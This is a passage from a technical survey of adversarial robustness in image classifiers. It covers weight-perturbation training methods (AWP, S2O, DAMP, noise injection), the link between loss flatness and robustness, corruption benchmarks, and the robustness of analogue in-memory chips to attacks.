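| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | TRADES with AWP | 60.38% | 64.71% | 28.6% | 30.2% |
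| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.78% | 80.99% | 44.3% | 44.4% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.73% | 81.86% | 46.4% | 47.8% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise in every row, and in most rows clean accuracy rises more. The first term accounts for most of the improvement. On the wide network, it raises TRADES from 53.0% to 54.0% on CIFAR-10, and the second term adds 0.2 points. The stronger attack also lowers accuracy more, as it should on a fixed network. With both terms, the first network in the table has 58.47% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 54.2% under AutoAttack, whereas CTRW's accuracy rose as the attacks got stronger.

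The results are sensitive to η. On an 18-layer ResNet, accuracy under AutoAttack with both terms was 48.4%, 49.7%, 50.3%, 48.9% and 49.6% as η rose from 0.05 to 0.4. Jin and colleagues used the best of these settings, 0.2, in their other experiments. It also worked on CIFAR-100 and other architectures, which suggests that the gain is not only due to chance in tuning η.

The paper does not show how much the noise contributes. Its baselines are ordinary TRADES and TRADES with AWP, on the grounds that the zeroth term alone is almost the same as TRADES. Testing the noisy attack without the two penalties, and the penalties without the noisy attack, would separate their effects. The penalties probably account for most of the benefit, because plain noise failed in the comparison with AWP.

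Random weight deletion can also be used only during training. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) repeatedly deletes, or "forgets", a random share of the weights in the network's later layers during adversarial training. Robust accuracy on the training images fell from 92% to 69%, and the gap between training and test images shrank from 47.56 points to about 12.54. This implies that robust test accuracy rose from about 44% to 56%. However, the baseline had overfitted badly, and early stopping would have recovered part of the difference.

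### S2O and correlated weights

In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) treat the weights as correlated random variables, as in coloured noise injection, but only in the theory behind their method. They prove a bound on the network's error rate on new images when an attacker can change each image by up to a fixed Euclidean distance. With high probability, this rate is at most the error rate on attacked training images, counting correct classifications by a small margin as errors, plus an extra term. This term shrinks with more training images and grows with the allowed distance, the size of the weights and the strength of the correlations.

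The bound is tighter when the correlation matrix has a large determinant and a small largest eigenvalue. For two weights with correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r² and the largest eigenvalue is 1 + |r|. Both equal 1 at r = 0. At r = 0.9, the determinant falls to 0.19 and the eigenvalue rises to 1.9, so the bound is looser.

The theorem motivates the method but doesn't prove that a network with less correlated weights is more robust. The random weights in the bound are the trained weights plus noise, and whoever applies the bound can choose the noise. Independent noise always gives the tightest bound, whatever the trained weights are.

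In practice, S2O makes further approximations by estimating the correlations from the curvature of the loss, splitting the estimate into a part that depends on the activations and a part that depends on the later layers, and keeping only the first. It then applies the penalty to the last layer alone. The penalty needs no random weights and in effect discourages correlations between the features that enter the final layer, on both clean and attacked images.

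The strength of the penalty, α, matters a great deal. On an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| α | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain adversarial training) | 82.41% | 52.77% | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 83.22% | 53.82% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.65% | 55.11% | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 83.43% | 54.59% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 82.89% | 54.24% | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 82.54% | 52.92% | 46.7% |

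At α = 0.1, S2O gains 2.3 points under PGD but only 1.2 under AutoAttack. At α = 0.3, the default in most of the other experiments, it gains 1.5 points under PGD but loses 0.6 under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone can make a loss look like a gain even on a fixed network.

S2O raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.7% to 54.1% when combined with TRADES on a wide ResNet. When added to TRADES with AWP, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 56.2% to 55.9% but raised accuracy under PGD by 1.45 points. With a million synthetic training images, the gains were 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. S2O produced its largest CIFAR gains with a recent training method designed to preserve clean accuracy, raising robust accuracy from 50.77% to 53.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.18% to 27.09% on CIFAR-100. Two transformers gained 2.2 and 3.4 points on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

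### Gains and training time

The table gives the range of changes under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255, with the settings that each method's designers chose:

| Method | Change in robust accuracy | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| AWP | +0.5 to +3.1 points | about 8% |
| Randomised adversarial training | +0.1 to +1.7 points | 42% |
| S2O | −0.3 to +2.9 points | about 20% |

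AWP adds relatively little time because adversarial training is already slow. Ten steps of PGD and one weight update need 11 gradient computations per batch, and AWP adds one more. In ordinary training, where each update needs only one gradient, the same idea (known there as sharpness-aware minimisation) doubles the number of gradient computations.

Randomised adversarial training also needs twice the memory. On one A100 GPU, a wide ResNet took 1,666 seconds per epoch with TRADES and 2,362 with both extra terms, so 200 epochs would take about 131 hours instead of 93. At test time, all three methods are as fast as an ordinary network.

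Extra training data improves robust accuracy more than weight perturbation does. In the tests by Stutz and colleagues, adding unlabelled images raised it by 5.7 points over plain adversarial training with early stopping. AWP and S2O give small gains on top of extra data, which suggests that all of these methods partly address the same overfitting.

### Whether flatness explains robustness

A basic difficulty is that flatness can change when a network's weights are rescaled, even if the function it computes stays the same. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and have the same adversarial examples. But the trace of the Hessian at these minima is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. Stutz and colleagues rescaled the weights of an adversarially trained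 ResNet and changed the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the scaling, without affecting its robustness.

Scaling the noise to the size of each layer's weights avoids this problem. AWP limits its perturbation in this way, while randomised adversarial training uses the same σ everywhere. Stutz and colleagues used proportional noise to measure flatness, which they defined as the average rise in loss on attacked images when the weights are randomly perturbed. Across many adversarially trained networks, this average rise had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images. The rise under the worst weight change, which AWP minimises, had a correlation of 0.54.

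The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks, as a few of their networks show. Flatness here is from the last epoch, and a lower number means a flatter minimum:

| Training | Rise in loss under random noise | AutoAttack, last epoch | AutoAttack, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| AWP | 0.35 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
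| Entropy-SGD (seeks flat minima) | 0.28 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

Entropy-SGD found the flattest minimum of all the methods they list, but with early stopping it was less robust than plain adversarial training. AWP and extra unlabelled images produced almost equally flat minima, but their robust accuracies differed by about five points. Flatness seems to track overfitting well, but to be a much weaker predictor of robustness once early stopping has controlled overfitting. Wu and colleagues had similarly found that adversarial training with early stopping had the flattest loss of the methods they compared, but not the highest robust accuracy. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) still describes flatness as strongly correlated with robust generalisation.

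A more direct argument for flatness does not depend on overfitting. In a linear classifier, changing the image has the same effect on the score as some change to the weights, so a network that tolerates weight changes ought to tolerate image changes. For the 3,072-weight classifier from the start and a mid-grey image, a carefully chosen weight change about 6% as long as the weight vector can shift the score as far as an attack at ε = 8/255. A random weight change of that length typically shifts it about 55 times less. Flatness under random weight noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to the attack, for the same reason that tolerance of random pixel noise is.

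Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, worked out what flatness measures in the last layer of a network. If φ(x) is the list of features that enter this layer, W its weights and pⱼ the probability it gives to class j, their measure of sharpness is

$$\|W\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

This formula does not include the correct label. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.02 when it gives 99% probability to either class, whether right or wrong. Along the path of a PGD attack on an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, sharpness peaked at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. The adversarial examples ended up in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong.

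Walter and colleagues also multiplied the last layer's weights by up to 50, which makes the network more confident and flattens the loss around most images. Small changes to an image then had almost no effect on the loss until it rose sharply. The scaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so the adversarial examples stay the same. They would be harder to find by following the gradient, so this flatness is a form of gradient masking. These networks weren't adversarially trained, so the results don't directly contradict the correlation that Stutz and colleagues found, which concerns the loss on attacked images.

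They concluded that flatness guarantees robustness only very close to an image, and gave a formula for how close. Opazo (2026) showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that the formula is wrong because it assumes that the gradient of the loss is zero for every training image, when training only makes the average gradient zero. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples have the same input, but two have one label and the third has the other. The classifier minimises its average loss by giving the majority label a probability of two thirds, which leaves a nonzero gradient for each example. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a majority example by more than 210 times what the formula allows. The formula omits the first-order term, which averages out for random noise but not for an attacker who can choose the direction.

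A flat loss under a weak training attack can also be misleading. Networks trained on one-step attacks sometimes abruptly lose their resistance to longer attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) traced a straight path from the weights of a robust network to those of one that had undergone this failure. Along the path, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while robustness to ten-step PGD fell by 69–77%.

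Flattening the loss with AWP does not guarantee informative gradients either. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) trained ten networks on CIFAR-100 with TRADES and AWP, using a weaker than usual penalty on the difference between predictions. Their average accuracy was 28.80% under ten steps of PGD and 10.05% under AutoAttack. PGD overestimated robustness in all ten runs, which the paper attributes to small rugged areas that survive when the loss becomes flatter overall.

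## Weight noise in training against corrupted images and noisy chips

Training with random weight noise did little to protect fixed networks from attacks, but it helps much more against disturbances that don't depend on the network's gradients. These include fog, camera shake and heavy compression, which change the image, and imperfect hardware, which changes the weights.

### How corruption error works

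Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C, the standard test for corrupted images, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. They advise against training on these corruptions, because a network can learn to handle one type of blur without improving on another.

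If E_{s,c} is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The mean corruption error is the mean of these ratios over all 15 corruption types.

Suppose AlexNet's error rates in fog are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and a newer network's are 30%, 40%, 50%, 65% and 80%. The newer network's corruption error is 265/350, or 76%. But the newer network also makes fewer errors on clean images. To account for this difference, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from every term. With clean error rates of 44% for AlexNet and 24% for the newer network, the relative corruption error is 145/130, or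 112%, so the newer network loses more accuracy to fog than AlexNet does. ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 76.7% and a relative one of 105.0%, which is the same pattern in a real network.

Corruption error is an average over disturbances, while robust accuracy depends on the worst disturbance within a budget, and neither determines the other. Adversarial examples can be far too rare to affect an average, as in the linear classifier from the start. Fog can change a pixel by much more than eight brightness levels, so robustness within an eight-level budget doesn't guarantee robustness to fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers had already bypassed as a defence against attacks, still cut the rate at which minor everyday changes to small photographs altered a ResNet-50's prediction by 41%.

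As with the noisy brain scans, gradient masking cannot inflate the results of corruption tests.

### Multiplying the weights

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, start from the fact that a change in a layer's input can have the same effect as a change in its weights. Take the toy matrix with the input (1, 2), and let a corruption raise the second value by 10%:

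$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2.2\\2&4.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}8.4\\10.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Scaling an input value therefore has the same effect as scaling the matching column of weights. Adding εⱼ to the input xⱼ has the same effect as multiplying column j by 1 + εⱼ/xⱼ. This factor does not exist when xⱼ is zero, as many activations are, although Trinh and colleagues write that it always exists. The factor also differs between images. Adding 0.2 to an input gives a factor of 1.1 if the original value is 2, and a factor of 3 if it is 0.1.

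Their method, data augmentation via multiplicative perturbations (DAMP), uses random factors in place of real corruptions. Each training step has three parts:

1. Split the batch of images into equal parts.
2. For each part, multiply every weight by its own draw from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and compute the gradient at these weights.
3. Average the gradients and use them to update the original weights, with the usual penalty on large weights.

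DAMP computes one gradient per image, so it takes about as long as ordinary training, and the finished network has no randomness. It multiplies each weight by a separate factor, so the outputs of the two rows of the toy matrix may change as if the rows had received different inputs. Ordinary dropout fits the argument about columns better, since it multiplies a whole column by 0 or 1.

The noise also acts as a penalty. Replacing σ with σ|wᵢ| in the earlier Taylor expansion gives

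$$\mathbb E\,[L(w\circ\xi)] \approx L(w)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}$$

where w∘ξ means each weight times its factor. This penalty avoids the earlier problem with rescaled weights. For the two equivalent pairs of weights whose Hessian traces were 2 and 100.01, the new sum is 2 in both cases. Additive noise lacks this advantage, which may be why an additive version of DAMP was only slightly better than ordinary training on corrupted images.

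The printed algorithm does not quite minimise this loss. By the chain rule, each entry of the gradient should also be multiplied by its factor ξᵢ, but step 2 omits this. For a linear model with squared error, the omission would make the average update the same as without noise. In a deep network, the noise still affects training, but only because the curvature changes with the weights.

On CIFAR-100, Trinh and colleagues compared DAMP with training directly on corrupted images. They divided by the errors of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet's, so values below 1 are improvements:

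| Training | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Fog | Clean images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMP | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Half the images with zoom blur | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.86 |
| Half the images with Gaussian noise | 0.42 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.93 |

Training on noisy images worked very well against noise but increased errors on foggy images by half. Training on zoom-blurred images gave a better average result than DAMP but somewhat lowered accuracy on clean images. DAMP improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

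### Random and worst-case changes

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the counterpart of AWP in ordinary training, replaces DAMP's random change with a worst-case one. With a step of length ρ and a learning rate η, its update is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}\right)$$

ASAM, an adaptive version of SAM, limits the change relative to the size of each weight. For weights of 2 and 1 with equal gradients, SAM moves both by 0.71ρ, while ASAM moves them by 1.79ρ and 0.45ρ. Trinh and colleagues show that ASAM is essentially the worst-case counterpart of DAMP. Like SAM, ASAM takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

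On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, ASAM had the lowest error on both clean and corrupted images. DAMP beat dropout throughout and beat SAM on most corrupted images. The ImageNet tests also used a second set of ten corruptions, and the table gives error rates averaged over the two sets. The transformer trained for 200 epochs with dropout or DAMP and for 100 with SAM or ASAM, so that all four methods took about the same time.

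| Network | Training | Clean error | Corrupted error | FGSM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Dropout | 23.6% | 61.7% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-50 | DAMP | 23.8% | 58.7% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 23.2% | 60.5% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ASAM | 22.8% | 59.1% | 89.7% |
| Small transformer | Dropout | 28.7% | 65.9% | 91.0% |
| Small transformer | DAMP | 23.8% | 55.6% | 84.3% |
| Small transformer | SAM | 23.9% | 55.7% | 87.6% |
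| Small transformer | ASAM | 24.0% | 55.4% | 85.9% |

DAMP reduces error on corrupted images by three points on ResNet-50 and ten on the transformer. About half of the transformer's gain comes from better general accuracy, because its error on clean images also falls by five points. The transformer results are from single runs, so the small differences between DAMP, SAM and ASAM are weak evidence of which method is better.

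The FGSM column is the only adversarial test. When the attack can change each pixel by roughly two brightness levels, DAMP raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 9.3% to 11.7%. FGSM takes only one gradient step, and PGD would probably remove much of the remaining accuracy. The argument about columns of weights applies to an attacker's changes as well as to fog, but DAMP's independent random factors almost never line up the way an attacker's do.

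### Noise shaped like the disturbance

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) add noise to the activations of one hidden layer rather than to the weights. Their motivation is that neurons in the cortex respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture.

One method passes clean and altered versions of the training images through a trained network and records how the activations in one layer change. It then freezes the network up to that layer and retrains the later layers on clean images, using Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the recorded changes. The noise apparently stays on at test time too.

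Suppose a blur shifts two activations by either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Structured noise also moves them together:

$$C_{\text{structured}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_{\text{unstructured}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both kinds of noise have the same total variance, but unstructured noise puts half of it in the direction (1, −1), which the blur never affects. A third version keeps only the diagonal of the covariance, so the noise is independent across units but its variance can differ between them. In this example, this version is the same as unstructured noise.

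The main tests used a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, with noise in its second layer. The attacks had a budget of 0.16, or about 41 brightness levels.

| Image change | Structured | Diagonal | Unstructured | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Random black square | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Lower contrast | 49% | 18% | 16% | 23% |
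| Gaussian noise | 82% | 70% | 62% | 59% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

Structured noise worked best for nine of the ten natural changes, all except elastic distortion. But Preble and colleagues built the noise for each test from the same type and strength of change they were testing. Noise built from one natural change usually gave little or no protection against another, except in a few similar pairs such as Gaussian and impulse noise, or snow and brightness. A network trained directly on the altered images would be a fairer comparison than unstructured noise, since it would use the same information.

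The evidence on attacks is weaker because Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging the attacker's gradients over the noise. More noise raised accuracy under AutoPGD, AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD, from 45% to 55% at a budget of 0.10. It did not help in the same way against Square Attack or natural changes, and it lowered accuracy under motion blur from 70% to 64%. This pattern would make sense if the extra noise mainly disrupted the attacker's gradients. Weight noise built from images with Gaussian noise protected about as well as weight noise built from attacks, so matching the attack's own directions cannot explain much of the benefit. Adversarial training reached 74% accuracy under PGD at the same budget, compared with 57% for structured noise.

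### More noise in training than in use

Weight noise is a practical problem for analogue chips, which store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory device. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents along a shared wire add up, so a grid of devices (a crossbar) multiplies a vector by a matrix without moving the weights. This saves energy, but the conductances are never exactly right. Designers often compensate with hardware-aware training, which simulates the chip's errors while the network learns. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, developed a version with a realistic model of the crossbar.

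The usual assumption is that the training noise should match the noise in use. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, tested this on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, using Gaussian noise scaled to the largest weight in each filter. They averaged the accuracies over ten noise draws and three training runs:

| Training | No noise in use | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
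|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.31% | 77.24% | 71.95% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| Noise, σ = 0.03 | 78.96% | 77.57% | 75.82% | 67.97% | 52.57% |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 78.69% | 77.65% | 76.26% | 70.43% | 56.55% |
| Noise, σ = 0.06 | 78.04% | 77.15% | 75.97% | 71.04% | 59.27% |
| Noise, σ = 0.08 | 77.05% | 76.24% | 75.15% | 70.96% | 61.36% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.27% | 79.12% | 76.82% | 66.51% | 52.93% |

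Training with random noise raises accuracy by up to 14.8 points when the noise in use is σ = 0.05. Similar training noise made no real difference to adversarial robustness in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where the disturbance at test time was an attack on the image.

At every noise level, the best training noise was larger than the noise in use. Its advantage over training with noise equal to that in use was 0.01 points at σ = 0.02, 0.44 at 0.03, 0.61 at 0.05 and 1.97 at 0.07. The first gain is negligible and the next two are not much larger than the variation between training runs, so the finding matters mainly for very noisy chips. The best training noise for σ = 0.07 may be above 0.08, the largest value tested.

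Jacobson and colleagues explain the result with a bound on new images. The expected loss with noise σ_test is at most

$$\mathbb E_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{\text{train}}^2)}\big[L_{\text{train}}(w+u)\big]+h\!\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}\right)$$

where σ_train is larger than σ_test and h is an increasing function. More training noise usually raises the first term and lowers the second, so matching the two noise levels need not give the lowest bound. A lower bound does not guarantee a lower loss, but one experiment on Tiny-ImageNet fits the explanation. The network with the most training noise had the highest noisy loss on the training images, yet the best noisy accuracy on new ones.

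Training with SAM works better than training with random weight noise when the chip's noise is small, and worse when it is large. Increasing SAM's perturbation size ρ, which should help with larger noise, pushed the network into flat regions where the gradients were too small for training to make progress. Raising the perturbation gradually from zero helped both methods. At σ = 0.07, the best accuracy rose from 61.36% to 65.27% for random noise and from 53.61% to 60.24% for SAM.

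The paper then simulates two memory technologies with more realistic errors. On resistive memory, which has large errors, ordinary training gave 65.61% accuracy, SAM up to 68.42% and random noise up to 74.33%. On SONOS flash memory, whose errors are about a tenth as large, ordinary training gave 79.31%, SAM up to 80.84% and random noise up to 78.95%. Random noise therefore did worse than ordinary training on SONOS, although the paper concludes that both methods improve on it.

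### Attacking an analogue chip

Any noise already present in analogue chips might provide a random defence. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated crossbars whose errors come mostly from resistance in the wires and devices. When the attacker computed gradients as if the hardware were exact, the crossbar raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 35 points under PGD, but only with a budget of one brightness level. Above two levels the advantage disappeared. Attacks that included a model of the crossbar bypassed the protection, depending on how closely the model matched the target.

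Square Attack, which uses no gradients, seemed to give stronger evidence, with average gains of 24 to 50 points. But Roy and colleagues made the Square Attack images on exact hardware too. The attack stops as soon as it causes an error, so its images may well not cause errors on a slightly different network. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) reports that adversarially trained networks on simulated crossbars became less robust to small perturbations and more robust to large ones, again when the attacker did not know about the hardware.

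Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran the first such experiments on a real chip. The IBM chip had 64 cores and could hold about 4.2 million weights, each stored in four phase-change memory devices. A small ResNet, retrained with weight noise, had 87.80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in exact arithmetic and 84.31% on the chip. The attacks were PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel, which searches without gradients for a few pixels to change.

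In the main comparison, all three attacks succeeded less often on the chip than on the exact networks or on a digital accelerator with rounded weights. However, the attackers built the attack images for the chip on a simulation of it, so these were transfer attacks. For the other networks, they built and tested the attacks on the same system.

The next test gave the attacker full access. For PGD, Lammie and colleagues recorded the inputs to every layer as each image passed through the chip, then computed gradients in exact arithmetic on a copy of the network. To estimate the copy's weights, they ran 2,000 multiplications on each crossbar and found the weights that best fitted the measured outputs. On 1,000 test images, these attacks worked better than those built on the simulation, but less well than attacks on the digital accelerator.

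This attacker fitted weights to 2,000 measurements, which removes much of the random error in reading them, but recorded activations and outputs from only a single noisy pass at each PGD step. Lammie and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over repeated passes, so the remaining advantage may partly reflect a weak attack.

Lammie and colleagues simulated one kind of chip noise at a time, and their results raise further doubts about the value of fresh randomness. Programming a chip introduces errors once, while reading it introduces new errors on every use. When both were adjusted to reduce clean accuracy by the same amount, they gave about the same protection against PGD. One-off errors leave a fixed network, which an attacker could measure once and then attack with nearly exact gradients. Redrawing the noise therefore added little or no protection, unless the simulated attacker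 worked from a different set of errors than the one under test. Noise in a layer's outputs protected better than noise in its weights for the same loss of accuracy.

Training a network to tolerate a chip's faults may make it more robust to attack even when it doesn't run on the chip. The retrained network was harder to attack than the original in exact arithmetic, where its output has no randomness. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports a significant improvement even when the designer has limited knowledge of the faults to expect. AutoAttack would be a suitable check for the deterministic networks.

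Chip designers, meanwhile, are trying to remove the noise. *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) proposes averaging each layer's output over repeated passes to bring it closer to the noise-free value. The paper notes that passes through such hardware take little time and energy, so an attacker with access to the chip could also repeat them at every PGD step and average the gradients. The conductances drift, so the attacker would have to re-estimate the weights occasionally during a long attack.
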